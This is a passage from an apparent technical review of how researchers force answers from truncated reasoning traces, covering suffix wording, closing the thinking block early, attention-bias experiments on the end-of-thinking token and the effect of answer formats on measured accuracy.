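The simplest suffix only closes the thinking block. Ballon and colleagues used it for gpt-oss, and Carlon and colleagues call it the neutral closure. Other suffixes also give the model a reason to stop. In *Your Models Have Thought Enough*, Han, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained models to stop reasoning sooner. They cut traces with a cue claiming that the model already had enough information. *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) examines which parts of a trace a model can do without, and uses the opening words of an answer as its suffix.

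| Element | Example | What it adds to the prompt | How it could change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare closure | The end-of-thinking token alone | Only a sign that the reasoning has ended | The form of the answer depends entirely on earlier instructions |
| Time pressure | "Considering the limited time by the user, I have to give the solution" | A reason to answer before the work is complete | The model may favour a guess, or the latest candidate, over a further calculation |
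| Claim of sufficiency | "Wait, I have enough information to get the final answer" | An assertion about the reasoning so far | The model may treat a partial result as the answer |
| Format cue | "Therefore, the answer is", then an opening box | The place where the answer starts, and often a link to the text before it | The model may complete the phrase with whatever the last sentence produced |

The last column lists possibilities, which the pencil trace from the first section can illustrate. After the first sentence of the trace, the model still has to subtract 15 from 84. A claim that it has enough information is premature at that point, and the easiest answer consistent with the claim is 84, which is already in the trace. After the next sentence, the subtraction is done and the claim is true. The claim could therefore lower accuracy at early cuts and leave it unchanged at late ones, which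 would be a position-dependent bias.

A format cue could lead to a wrong answer at a different cut point. The third sentence of the pencil trace checks the result and ends with "84 ÷ 7 = 12". If the trace is cut there, "Therefore, the answer is" comes right after 12, although the correct answer is 69.

Many suffixes combine several elements. Han and colleagues' cue opens with "Wait", which often introduces a doubt in a reasoning trace, followed by a claim that the information is sufficient and then "Therefore, the final answer is". If this cue changed an answer, a researcher couldn't tell which part was responsible. Carlon and colleagues tested a milder sentence, "Based on my reasoning so far, my answer is:", which refers to the reasoning but contains no mention of time and no claim that the work is complete.

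Even a bare closure depends on wording elsewhere in the prompt. Ballon and colleagues could use one because their system message, the developer's instruction at the start of the conversation, had already asked the model to answer with a single letter.

There is some evidence that a sentence about earlier reasoning can change how a model uses it. DeepSeek-R1 stopped reproducing the digits Cui and colleagues had altered once its reply began by rejecting the earlier thinking. But that rejection was much stronger than any request in the table, and the model was free to recalculate.

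### Why early cuts leave more room for wording

Whether a new wording changes the recorded answer depends on how close the leading candidates are. Suppose that a model's most probable answer is a and its second most probable is b. Changing the suffix raises b's logit relative to a's by an amount δ. The most probable answer switches from a to b if

δ > ln( p(a) / p(b) )

At an early cut, a model might give A a probability of 0.45 and B a probability of 0.40. The right-hand side is then about 0.12, so a shift of 0.5 makes B about 1.5 times as probable as A. Near the end of the trace, the probabilities might be 0.99 and 0.01. The right-hand side is then about 4.6, and the same shift leaves A with more than 98 per cent of the probability. The wording shifts the logits by the same amount in both cases but changes the answer only at the early cut.

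Once a trace is complete, rewording the request probably changes very few answers. Carlon and colleagues forced answers after complete traces and compared each with the answer the model had given when it finished naturally. The two matched in 98.3 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the combination of model, benchmark and prompt.

### Tests that change the wording at a fixed cut

The clearest numbers come from complete traces. *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection* checked whether its usual suffix, "Therefore, the answer is" with an opening box, biased its accuracy figures. It compared this suffix with the opening box alone and with two longer phrases. The longer phrases were requests for the best answer "based only on the above" and for an answer "in one sentence". All four suffixes came after the end-of-thinking token and ended with the same opening box.

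The test covered six models from the gpt-oss, Gemma 4 and Qwen3 families, on 25 questions from each of two benchmarks, with one trace per question. On AIME25, a set of competition mathematics problems, average accuracy ranged from 67.3 to 68.7 per cent depending on the suffix. Each suffix had 150 answers per benchmark, so the worst wording produced 101 correct answers and the best 103. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, average accuracy was 93.3 per cent for every suffix.

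The researchers conclude that the suffix acts purely as a format cue, and they note that the AIME25 range is far smaller than the 13.1-point standard deviation between models. That comparison isn't very informative, because every suffix was tested on the same models and traces. Differences in ability between a small Gemma model and gpt-oss-120b don't show how precisely the experiment measures a suffix's effect.

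The larger limitation is that the suffixes were compared only on complete traces. The paper's main experiments delete up to 99 per cent of a trace, but they use the default suffix to obtain an answer. The researchers explain that they meant to check the upper limit on accuracy, not to repeat every deletion with every suffix. Their result therefore supports using any of the four phrases after complete reasoning, but it is much weaker evidence for prefixes that stop before the solution. They did not test wording that mentions time pressure or claims that the reasoning is already sufficient.

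Ballon and colleagues compared two wordings on incomplete traces. They repeated their Qwen3 experiments at every decile with a bare closure instead of the sentence about limited time. Accuracy, probability on the eventual answer, probability outside the options and flip rate showed the same qualitative patterns with either suffix.

This comparison also addresses a weakness in the main Qwen3 curves, where every prompt except the one at 0 per cent includes a sentence saying that the user has limited time. The first step of each curve therefore adds both that sentence and a tenth of the reasoning, whereas with a bare closure it adds only the reasoning. Because the overall pattern stayed the same, the sentence is unlikely to explain much of the rise. The bare closure also makes the Qwen3 results easier to compare with those for gpt-oss, which never received the sentence. However, the wording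 could still change answers to individual questions even when the average curves are similar.

Carlon and colleagues also tested different closures and report that these did not reverse the family-level pattern of results. They mainly asked whether one group of traces gave better early answers than another. A closure that raised accuracy by five points in both groups would not change that difference, so this check supports their comparison between groups more than it supports any single accuracy figure.

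One of their experiments, described in full at the end of this section, gives a more direct comparison. They scored unfinished Qwen3-14B traces twice, both times with the ordinary prompt. By their description, one readout ended with the sentence about limited time and the other with a bare closure. For 2,476 traces cut at 512 tokens, accuracy was 45.2 per cent with the sentence and 45.4 per cent with the bare closure. For 644 traces cut at 2,048 tokens, it was 40.2 and 40.1 per cent. Because the traces were unfinished, the result can't be due to a complete solution in the prefix. It is good evidence that the time-pressure sentence has little effect on average accuracy for this model and benchmark.

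The claim of sufficiency is harder to assess. In a pilot experiment, Han and colleagues cut short R1-Distill-7B's traces for MATH-500 problems and inserted their cue. Of the problems the model had originally solved, it still answered over 90 per cent correctly with the first three-quarters of the trace, roughly 75 per cent with the first half, and nearly 50 per cent with the first quarter. They concluded that the model accumulates most of the necessary information early.

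The cue's claim is almost the same as that conclusion. Adding it evidently didn't make up for the missing reasoning, since accuracy fell as the cut moved earlier. But the pilot compared cuts, not wordings, and the complete traces ended naturally, without the cue. The difference between a complete and a shortened trace therefore reflects both the removed reasoning and the added claim. Testing a bare closure at the same three cuts would separate these effects.

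The same problem affects another result from Han and colleagues. Some answers that were wrong after the complete trace became correct after a shortened one, and this happened more often with shorter prefixes. They attribute this to surplus reasoning that had misled the model. The cue may also have contributed, and so may chance, because a wrong answer that changes can become correct but can't get worse.

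### When equal accuracy hides different answers

Two wordings can produce the same accuracy even if their answers often differ. In an invented example, a researcher forces answers to ten four-option questions at the same point in the model's reasoning, first with a bare closure and then with a sentence about time pressure.

| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
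| Correct answer | A | B | C | D | A | B | C | D | A | B |
| Bare closure | A | B | C | D | A | B | A | A | C | D |
| Time pressure | A | B | C | D | B | A | C | D | C | A |

The model answers six questions correctly with each wording. Adding the time-pressure sentence makes its answers to questions 5 and 6 wrong and its answers to questions 7 and 8 right. It also replaces one wrong answer with another on question 10. Average accuracy therefore stays the same even though half of the answers change.

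The statistic that would reveal this is *item-level agreement*, the share of questions on which two wordings produce the same answer:

G(k) = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[ Aᵢ(k, s) = Aᵢ(k, s′) ]

Here n is the number of questions, Aᵢ(k, s) is the forced answer to question i at truncation point k with suffix s, and s′ is the alternative suffix. The bracketed term is 1 if the answers match and 0 if they don't. In the example, G is 5/10, or 50 per cent.

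Some of that agreement would occur by chance, because there are only four options. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (G − E) / (1 − E)

E is the agreement expected if the two sets of answers were unrelated. It is the sum, over all the letters, of one wording's share multiplied by the other's. The bare closure produces A, B, C and D in 40, 20, 20 and 20 per cent of cases, and the time-pressure sentence produces them in 30, 20, 30 and 20 per cent. E is therefore 0.12 + 0.04 + 0.06 + 0.04 = 0.26, and kappa is about 0.32. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

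A standard significance test would miss the changes as well. Ballon and colleagues use McNemar's test to compare accuracy under paired conditions. It counts the questions that only the first condition gets right, n₁₀, and those that only the second gets right, n₀₁, and calculates

χ² = (n₀₁ − n₁₀)² / (n₀₁ + n₁₀)

In the example both counts are 2, so the result is zero. It would still be zero with a thousand questions in the same proportions. The test compares the accuracy of the two conditions, so changes in opposite directions cancel out. The sum n₀₁ + n₁₀ would count those changes, but it would omit question 10, where both answers are wrong.

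Published averages limit how many answers could have switched between right and wrong when the suffix changed. On ZebraLogic, each of the four suffixes produced 10 wrong answers out of 150. For any two suffixes, the number of switches is between 0, if they failed on the same questions, and 20, if they failed on entirely different ones. On AIME25, the best suffix produced 47 wrong answers and the worst 49, so between 2 and 96 answers could have switched. The true number is probably near the low end because the traces were complete, but we can't confirm that from the averages.

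Individual answers matter most when a study estimates the point where a model's answer stops changing. Suppose two traces both end in D, and a researcher forces an answer at three cuts.

| | Trace 1 | Trace 2 | Average cut from which the answer stays at D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare closure | D, D, D | B, B, D | 2 |
| Time pressure | D, B, D | B, D, D | 2.5 |

With either wording, the forced answer matches the final answer in one trace at each of the first two cuts and in both traces at the last. Yet the answer appears to settle half a cut later with the time-pressure sentence. Identical accuracy curves can therefore lead to different conclusions about when reasoning becomes unnecessary. To rule this out, a study would have to report agreement at each cut, because a high average across the trace could hide low agreement near the start.

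### Instructions the model sees while it reasons

A forcing suffix comes after the prefix, so it can't affect how the model wrote it. An instruction in the original prompt can change which approach the model takes, how much it writes and when it stops. If a researcher cuts the trace at 512 tokens, the forced answer reflects all those changes. It may also reflect the instruction directly, because the instruction is still in the prompt when the model answers.

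Carlon and colleagues tested eight such instructions, and a condition with none, on Qwen3-14B. In each condition, they generated eight traces for each of 500 MMLU-Pro questions, for a total of 36,000 traces. Each question's eight traces used the same eight seeds in every condition. They recorded the answer available at 512 and at 2,048 tokens, keeping the model's natural answer if it had already finished. The table shows the results at 512 tokens.

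| Instruction | Median length of the full trace, in tokens | Finished by 512 tokens | Accuracy at 512 tokens | Difference from no instruction, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,083 | 20.3% | 59.7% | |
| An irrelevant number, 512 | 1,020 | 21.2% | 60.0% | +0.3 (−1.2 to +1.8) |
| A limited budget, without a number | 874 | 25.0% | 60.1% | +0.4 (−1.2 to +2.0) |
| At most 512 tokens, with advice on using them | 900 | 25.0% | 60.1% | +0.4 (−1.2 to +2.0) |
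| At most 2,048 tokens, with the same advice | 921 | 23.5% | 60.5% | +0.8 (−0.8 to +2.4) |
| At most 512 tokens, without advice | 924 | 24.1% | 60.9% | +1.2 (−0.3 to +2.7) |
| Reasoning will stop after exactly 512 tokens | 857 | 25.4% | 61.3% | +1.6 (+0.1 to +3.1) |
| Reasoning will stop after exactly 2,048 tokens | 900 | 23.0% | 60.7% | +1.0 (−0.4 to +2.4) |
| Be very concise and reach a usable answer quickly | 679 | 36.4% | 63.5% | +3.8 (+2.1 to +5.6) |

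The instruction to be concise had the largest effect, with an interval of 1.7 to 6.0 points after correction for the 16 comparisons between instructions and the ordinary condition. It also outperformed the exact warning about a 512-token stop by 2.3 points. By 2,048 tokens, its advantage had fallen to 1.0 point, with an interval from −0.4 to +2.4. In a separate sample of 500 questions, the advantage at 2,048 tokens was 2.7 points, so the instruction could still help at that stage.

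The exact warning raised accuracy by 1.6 points at 512 tokens, but the announced number doesn't seem to explain the gain. A false warning of a stop at 2,048 tokens raised accuracy by 1.0 point at the same cut. Carlon and colleagues tested whether accuracy was higher when the announced stop matched the real one. The matching warning did better than the other by about 0.6 points at 512 tokens, but worse by about 0.3 points at 2,048. Its average advantage was 0.1 points, with an interval from −0.6 to +0.8.

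Trace lengths support the same conclusion. Reducing the announced budget from 2,048 to 512 tokens shortened the median trace by only 21 tokens. In a related test, Carlon and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activations to identify which of four budgets the prompt had announced. On MMLU-Pro, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each budget) was 0.905 at the end of the prompt. Once the model began reasoning, accuracy mostly fell to that of a classifier trained on shuffled labels. The budget was evidently available to the model at the start but had little influence on the reasoning that followed.

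Part of the 3.8-point gain from the concise instruction comes from traces that finished in time and needed no forced answer. Carlon and colleagues compared each concise trace with the ordinary trace for the same question and seed. In 17.8 per cent of pairs, only the concise trace had finished by 512 tokens, and these pairs contributed 1.5 points. In another 61.9 per cent, neither trace had finished, and these pairs contributed 2.5 points. The remaining pairs slightly reduced the gain.

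Among the pairs where neither trace had finished, the concise traces were 4.0 points more accurate. This figure still combines the instruction's effects on the reasoning and on the answer, because the instruction was in the prompt during both. When Carlon and colleagues removed it before forcing the answer and used the same closure for both groups, the difference was 2.7 points (interval 0.6 to 5.0). Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from what the model wrote in its first 512 tokens, which rewording the request at the cut could not have changed.

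Instructions of this kind don't always help. Carlon and colleagues also added a numeric budget to gpt-oss's low, medium and high effort settings and forced answers at 512 tokens. In ten of the twelve comparisons, the interval for the change in accuracy included zero. On GPQA Diamond at medium effort, the added wording reduced gpt-oss-20b's accuracy by 5.6 points (interval 0.5 to 10.6). On MMLU-Pro at high effort, it raised the same model's accuracy by 2.7 points, but the lower end of the interval rounds to zero. With twelve comparisons, one or two such results could easily occur by chance.

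## What happens when the thinking block is closed from outside?

When spurious termination occurs and a model keeps reasoning after the researcher closes its thinking block, the recorded answer depends on reasoning that isn't in the prefix. A cut at 20 per cent of the trace then no longer shows how much reasoning went into the answer.

Researchers handle the thinking block in three main ways. The table shows each one applied to the pencil trace, which is cut after its first sentence, before the model has subtracted 15 from 84.

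| Readout | Text after the prefix | What the model can write before it names an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Open-block probe | "Final answer:" and an opening box, with no end-of-thinking token | Nothing |
| Free answer | *End-of-thinking token* | "84 − 15 = 69", and any further working |
| Supplied opening | *End-of-thinking token*, then "The final answer is" and an opening box | Nothing |

A free answer of 69 doesn't show that 69 was available after the first sentence, because the model may have written out the subtraction after the cut. An open-block probe and a supplied opening both prevent this later working. They differ in whether the model gets a sign that its reasoning is over.

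The researcher closes gpt-oss's reasoning by ending the analysis message and starting a new assistant message whose header names the final channel. A probe that leaves the block open would instead be a sentence inside the analysis message.

### Asking inside the open block

Two methods for saving computation rely on open-block probes. Yang, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models*, introduced DEER, which treats the word "Wait" as a chance to stop. When the model writes it, the program replaces it with a "final answer" cue and an opening box, and the model fills in a trial answer. The program then calculates a confidence score:

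C = ( ∏ᵢ max p(aᵢ) )^(1/n)

Here n is the number of tokens in the trial answer, and max p(aᵢ) is the probability of the most probable token at position i. If C exceeds 0.95, the program ends the reasoning and the model writes its conclusion. Otherwise, the program deletes the trial answer and the model continues its reasoning.

The other method is Dynasor, which Fu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiently Scaling LLM Reasoning with Certaindex*, built to schedule reasoning requests. It interrupts at regular intervals, for example every 64 tokens, with the text "Oh, I suddenly got the answer to the whole problem. Final Answer: boxed{". It records the answer and deletes both the probe and the response. To decide when to stop, it calculates how many of the last w answers match the newest one:

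Cₖ = (1/w) Σⱼ 1[ yⱼ = yₖ ], for j from k − w + 1 to k

If w is 3 and the threshold is 1, the series "84, 69, 69, 69" stops the model at the fourth probe. On AMC23, a set of competition problems, Fu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 wrote a median of 2,700 tokens but could answer such a probe correctly after a median of 830.

If the thinking block is left open, the model can resume its reasoning after the trial answer. Fu and colleagues therefore ignore any response that contains "wait" or "hmm". For Qwen3, DEER also requires the model to write the end-of-thinking token itself after the trial answer. *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026) tested the token and confidence conditions separately on MATH-500, and stopping on the token alone gave higher accuracy than stopping on confidence alone. What the model writes after a trial answer is therefore useful evidence about whether it had finished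 reasoning, and a researcher who inserts the end-of-thinking token loses that evidence.

The box itself may signal that the reasoning is ending. Koh and colleagues found a boxed answer within five characters of the end of complete R1-Distill-14B traces for 78 per cent of MATH-500 problems, but for only 9 per cent of GPQA Diamond questions. An open-block probe with a box therefore resembles a natural ending much more on competition mathematics than on multiple-choice science.

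### The empty block at position zero

For the zero point, researchers use an empty block with only a blank line between its two markers. If the model can then write freely, it may reason in its answer instead. Koh and colleagues used this template with a prompt that asked the model to reason step by step. Across five benchmarks, Qwen3-14B wrote an average of 2,903 tokens after an empty block, compared with 822 after a complete trace. Its average accuracy of 67.2 per cent "without reasoning" is therefore the accuracy of an ordinary chain of thought.

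Letting the model answer freely affects the start of an accuracy curve much more than the end. On GPQA Diamond, Qwen3-14B scored 54.0 per cent with an empty block and a free answer. Ballon and colleagues, who read the model's answer from the next-token probabilities, obtained 38.4 per cent for the same model and benchmark. With complete traces, the two studies' scores were 65.7 and 62.5 per cent. Other differences in prompts and decoding may also contribute, but the gap shrinks from about 16 points to 3, as one would expect if the free answer supplied the missing reasoning.

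QwQ-32B is an extreme case, because an empty thinking block hardly stops it from reasoning when it can answer freely. After an empty block, it wrote another end-of-thinking token on 60.3 per cent of questions, and its answers averaged 4,794 tokens, nearly as long as its ordinary traces, which averaged 4,868. Accuracy was 79.7 per cent with the empty block and 83.1 per cent with full reasoning. When Yang and colleagues made QwQ-32B skip its thinking phase on GPQA Diamond, it wrote slightly more tokens than usual and was about as accurate.

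### How often reasoning continues after a cut

Koh and colleagues measured the problem partway through traces, using four models and five benchmarks totaling 2,087 questions. They used DEER or Dynasor to choose where to stop, inserted the end-of-thinking token there, and let the model write freely with greedy decoding. Both methods used the same probe, a bold "Final Answer" heading followed by a box. Their version of Dynasor stopped after three matching answers, taken 256 tokens apart.

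They then counted how often the model produced a second end-of-thinking token in its answer. The table gives the average over the five benchmarks, with the lowest and highest benchmark results in brackets. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Second token with DEER | Second token with Dynasor |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 2.2 (0.0–6.7) | 2.5 (0.0–6.7) |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.3 (0.0–3.5) | 2.8 (0.8–4.6) |
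| R1-Distill-14B | 16.3 (3.3–26.7) | 28.4 (8.0–40.0) |
| QwQ-32B | 33.9 (9.6–57.5) | 22.8 (1.0–43.3) |

The rates differ widely between the two 14-billion-parameter models, so size alone doesn't explain them, and Koh and colleagues suggest that training may matter too. Second tokens appeared when the program closed the block at the reasoning limit, but not when the model ended its reasoning itself, which suggests that closing the block from outside triggers them.

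The rate also depended on how much reasoning the early stop removed. For R1-Distill-14B with DEER on MATH-500, it was low when the stop removed less than a fifth of the reasoning and about 40 per cent when it removed more than nine tenths. A free answer is therefore most likely to contain extra reasoning when the cut is early, so the resulting bias depends on the position of the cut.

Ordinary forced-answer experiments could show higher rates than these. DEER and Dynasor stop the model only when its trial answers look confident or stable, whereas a researcher who cuts the trace at 10% intervals also stops it mid-calculation.

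The text before the second token looks like reasoning. When R1-Distill-14B ran with DEER on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, the affected answers had a median of 4,674 tokens before the last such token and 463 after it. "Wait" appeared a median of 22 times before that token and never after it. On MATH-500, 93 per cent of affected answers had a boxed result just before the repeated token, much like the natural endings described above. The model seems to finish its reasoning in the answering phase, close it again and then write its usual answer.

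Koh and colleagues also compared the length of this extra text with the number of reasoning tokens saved by stopping early. Across 168 affected answers from R1-Distill-14B with DEER, the correlation was 0.67, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The tokens saved therefore account for about 45% of the variation in length. The length of the text after the second token had a correlation of 0.71 with the length of the model's uninterrupted answer.

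These correlations fit the idea that the model is making up for the reasoning it lost. But the 168 answers come from all five benchmarks, and hard problems tend to have both longer traces and longer continuations. Some of the correlation may therefore reflect differences in difficulty between benchmarks. Correlations within each benchmark would be more convincing.

### What a count of second tokens misses

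A model can reason in its answer without writing a second end-of-thinking token. Koh and colleagues checked for this by counting answers that contained "Wait". For Qwen3-14B with DEER, 70 answers did, and only 27 of them also contained a second end-of-thinking token. Of the other 43, 14 hit the length limit, so they might have produced one later.

R1-Distill-1.5B had 29 such answers with DEER. None of them had a second token, but 20 reached the length limit before they ended. Its low rate in the table is therefore weak evidence that it stopped reasoning cleanly.

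Koh and colleagues point out that, for any model and method, at most 4.3 per cent of questions had answers that contained "Wait", had no second token and finished before the limit. However, searching for "Wait" only catches hesitation, so it would miss a line such as "84 − 15 = 69", which is enough to change a forced answer. The Qwen3-14B results with an empty block show how large this gap can be, as the model averaged 2,903 tokens per answer without ever producing a second token.

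### The attention experiment

To find out why the inserted token fails, Koh and colleagues changed how strongly the model responds to it. When a language model calculates its next token, it gives each earlier token an *attention weight*, which controls how much information it takes from that position. The weights come from a softmax over scores. During the answering phase, the researchers added a constant α to the score of the inserted end-of-thinking token, in every layer of the network. If the token's weight was originally a, it becomes

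a′ = a·e^α / (1 − a + a·e^α)

A token with 1 per cent of the attention would instead receive about 7 per cent when α is 2 and 36 per cent when α is 4, with no change to the text of the prompt.

For R1-Distill-14B with DEER, an attention bias of 4 on the inserted end-of-thinking token reduced the average rate of second end-of-thinking tokens from 16.3 to 3.8 per cent. Average answer length fell from 1,252 to 667 tokens, and accuracy rose from 73.3 to 75.1 per cent. Applying the bias to the opening marker or to a token ten positions before the inserted one had no clear benefit, and applying it to the token immediately before made the problem worse. The effect is therefore specific to the end-of-thinking token, and too little attention to that token is a plausible reason why this model keeps reasoning.

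It explains less about QwQ-32B. With DEER, a bias of 2 reduced the model's rate only from 33.9 to 28.0 per cent, and accuracy fell by about two points. Because QwQ-32B often writes a second token even after an empty block, Koh and colleagues attribute much of its behaviour to a pattern it learned in training.

### Does the extra reasoning change the recorded answer?

If the extra reasoning helps the model reach its answer, suppressing it should reduce accuracy on the affected questions. Koh and colleagues split the R1-Distill-14B results by whether a second token had appeared without the bias, then applied a bias of 4 to the same prefixes.

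| Benchmark | Affected questions | Accuracy without and with the bias | Other questions | Accuracy without and with the bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 99 | 91.9% → 79.8% | 401 | 86.3% → 89.5% |
| GSM8K | 44 | 84.1% → 68.2% | 1,275 | 91.5% → 93.7% |
| GPQA Diamond | 18 | 77.8% → 72.2% | 180 | 50.6% → 52.2% |
| AMC 2023 | 9 | 100% → 100% | 31 | 80.6% → 83.9% |
| AIME 2024 | 8 | 50.0% → 50.0% | 22 | 50.0% → 54.5% |

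On MATH-500, the fall is 12 correct answers among the affected questions. Koh and colleagues conclude that the continued reasoning partly makes up for what the early stop removed. If so, some of the free answers that looked correct at the cut came from later reasoning.

The bias itself could also have impaired the model, because giving one token a third of the attention leaves less for the question and the reasoning. When the researchers raised α to 8, the model's output became unstable. But general impairment at α = 4 is hard to reconcile with the results on the other questions, where accuracy rose on all five benchmarks.

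A more serious concern is how the groups were formed. An answer counts as affected only if the model produced a second token, so that group over-represents continuations that reached a conclusion. For R1-Distill-14B with DEER, another 41 answers contained "Wait" but hit the length limit before a second token, and these are counted with the other questions. Almost any change to the model's output might make the affected group look worse and the other group look better. A fair test would regenerate the same answers with a neutral change, such as a different random seed, and measure how much accuracy shifted.

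Evidence that doesn't involve the attention bias supports the same conclusion. DEER stopped QwQ-32B on 443 of the MATH-500 problems, and on 111 of them the trial answer inside the open block was wrong. The model then wrote a second end-of-thinking token in 76.6 per cent of these cases, compared with about 35 per cent when the trial answer was correct, a rate calculated from Koh and colleagues' counts.

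Yet QwQ-32B's free answers were wrong on only 39 of the 500 problems, so at least 72 of the 111 wrong trial answers must have become correct after the program closed the block. Some of the trial answers may have counted as wrong only because of the probe's 30-token limit. Even so, the two readouts gave very different results from the same prefix, and the free answer had thousands of extra tokens to find the solution. Even the 26 answers without a second token had a median length of 4,834 tokens.

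### Supplying the opening words of the answer

Adding text around the end-of-thinking token can also stop the reasoning. Koh and colleagues tested several additions on R1-Distill-14B, with the same DEER stopping points each time. The figures are averages over the five benchmarks.

| Change to the suffix or decoding | Accuracy | Second token | Answer length, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3% | 16.3% | 1,252 |
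| Another end-of-thinking token after the first | 73.3% | 4.4% | 761 |
| A sentence announcing the final answer, before the token | 74.6% | 0.1% | 444 |
| An opening box after the token | 74.2% | 1.6% | 136 |
| A ban on writing the token again | 69.4% | 0.0% | 2,189 |

A low rate of second tokens isn't enough. The ban removed them entirely, but answers became longer and less accurate, presumably because the model could not mark the end of its renewed reasoning. The opening box worked much better, with answers averaging only 3 tokens on GPQA Diamond. On AIME 2024 they still averaged 603 tokens, so the model sometimes filled the box and then kept writing. When that happens, the recorded answer depends on whether the program keeps the first or last box.

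The box cost no accuracy here, but DEER had already selected prefixes after which the model could fill a box with confidence. Ehab, El Gadarri and colleagues (2026), in *OS-Pruner*, tested supplied openings under less favourable conditions. OS-Pruner is a small add-on that decides after each paragraph whether a model should stop reasoning. In training, it receives the reward

r = A − λL

where A is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, L is the number of reasoning tokens, and λ is the cost of each token. At λ = 0.0001, another 1,000 tokens are worthwhile only if they raise the chance of a correct answer by at least 10 points. Higher values of λ make the model stop earlier.

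Ehab and colleagues normally close the thinking block and start a boxed answer, but they repeated their tests with free-form answers. The table shows results for R1-Distill-7B on AIME 2024 and 2025 problems, with 16 samples per problem. Reasoning lengths are rounded because they differ slightly between the two sets of runs.

| Reasoning before the stop, in tokens | Accuracy with a supplied box | Accuracy with a free answer | Length of the free answer, in tokens |
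|---|---|---|---|
| 9,900 (no early stop) | 48.0% | 46.4% | 366 |
| 8,000 | 44.6% | 45.3% | 730 |
| 6,500 | 41.2% | 45.2% | 2,211 |
| 3,600 | 33.0% | 44.2% | 5,220 |

Stopping the model's reasoning earlier mainly moved the work into the answer. In all three rows with an early stop, reasoning and answer together come to about 8,800 tokens (last column). This explains why the model loses only two points with free answers when it stops after 3,600 tokens, but 15 with a supplied box. The two-point loss is therefore not evidence that most of the reasoning was unnecessary.

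With gpt-oss-20b, by contrast, free answers give nearly the same curve as supplied openings. At the setting in the table's last row, the model scored 50.5 per cent with a supplied box and 51.0 per cent with a free answer, and its free answers averaged 126 tokens. At a higher token cost, the scores were 29.4 and 31.9 per cent, and free answers averaged 182 tokens. Ehab and colleagues attribute the similarity to the model's better training in following instructions. Its longer channel switch might also help, since repeating the end-of-thinking token helped R1-Distill-14B, but neither study tested that explanation.

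### The case for each readout

Free answers are closer to real use. An engineer who closes the block early and returns whatever the model writes also gets, and pays for, the extra reasoning. A test of such a system should therefore allow free answers and count the tokens both before and after the closure. Stopping R1-Distill-7B at 3,600 tokens saved about 14 per cent, but counting only the tokens in the thinking block would put the saving at more than 60 per cent.

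A model may also leave necessary work for the answering phase when nobody interrupts it. Ehab and colleagues found that R1-Distill-7B, with complete traces on MATH-500, scored 91.8 per cent when it answered freely but only 77.4 per cent with a supplied box. They explain that many problems have non-numerical answers, such as polynomials, and the trace sometimes contains the method but not the result. A supplied box then forces the model to guess or to finish the work without writing it down.

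The argument for supplying the opening of the answer is that it ties the answer more closely to the prefix. A readout that allows 5,220 more tokens can't show which answer was available after 3,600. The drawback is that the model may fill the box with a guess, such as the 84 in the pencil example.

Free answers don't always score higher than answers with a supplied opening, so the two can't be treated as upper and lower limits on what the model can do at a cut. Even on the easy arithmetic of GSM8K, the better choice for R1-Distill-7B depended on where its reasoning stopped. With early stops, it scored 87.8 per cent with a supplied box and 85.0 per cent with free answers. With complete traces, it scored 88.7 per cent with the box and 90.6 per cent with free answers.

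## How do restrictions on the answer format change the result?

Giving the model an answer box to fill can produce a different result from letting it answer freely after the same reasoning prefix, partly because different responses count as answers in each format. Every format excludes some responses, so the researcher needs a rule for handling them.

| Format | What the model can't express | How a readout fails |
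|---|---|---|
| One letter, scored from next-token probabilities | An answer outside the options, or the lack of an answer | It rarely fails visibly, because some letter always ranks highest |
| A short answer in a box | Working or doubt, unless the text continues after the box | The box is still open at the token limit, or the program can't interpret its content |
| A free answer that another model grades | Very little, if the token limit is generous | The grader returns the wrong verdict or none |
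| A letter or "not yet known" | How close it is to an answer | The model abstains when it could answer, or guesses when it can't |

Format rules can also affect how a model works out its answer. In *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024), Tam, Wu and colleagues found that language models reasoned less accurately when they had to reply in a structured format such as JSON, and that stricter rules generally did more harm. A format imposed after the trace stops cannot change the trace, but it can still keep the model from doing useful work before it answers. R1-Distill-7B, for example, lost 14 points on MATH-500 when the prompt supplied the answer box after a complete trace.

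The format also determines how often a guess is right. Carlon and colleagues wrote 96 four-option questions that contained no information about the answer, and attached scripted traces that named the correct letter only after the first 64 tokens. When the trace was cut at 64 tokens, nothing in the question or the trace indicated the answer, but the letter readout still recorded one, and it was right on 25 per cent of the questions. At 512 tokens it was right on all of them.

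Lucky guesses matter more when the measure is the first correct answer along a trace, as in Zhai and colleagues' study. With four options, the chance of at least one correct answer in four independent guesses is 1 − (3/4)⁴, or 68 per cent, and with ten options it is 34 per cent. The real effect is smaller because successive forced answers aren't independent, and Zhai and colleagues largely avoid the problem by using mathematics problems with open answers. Using the same measure on GPQA Diamond would count many lucky guesses as early correct answers.

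### Valid-option mass and rescaling

If Y is the set of permitted letters and p(y) is the next-token probability of letter y, the valid-option mass M and the rescaled probability q are

M = Σ p(y), for all y in Y

q(y) = p(y) / M

Suppose that a question has two options, A and B, and a researcher reads the model's probabilities at an early and a late cut.

| | p(A) | p(B) | All other tokens | M | q(A) |
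|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early cut | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.6 |
| Late cut | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.6 |

A is one and a half times as probable as B at both cuts. If the researcher only wants to know which letter the model favours when nothing else is allowed, the result from q is the same at both cuts.

They are not equally good evidence of what the model would write. At the early cut, the other 0.70 might belong to an opening box, with the letter inside it. If the model would then write B nine times out of ten, the total probability of B is 0.12 + 0.63 = 0.75, and the ranking reverses. At the late cut no such reversal is possible, since B would reach only 0.43 even if all the remaining probability led to it. In general, the leading option a is certain to stay ahead of its rival b if

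p(a) − p(b) > 1 − M

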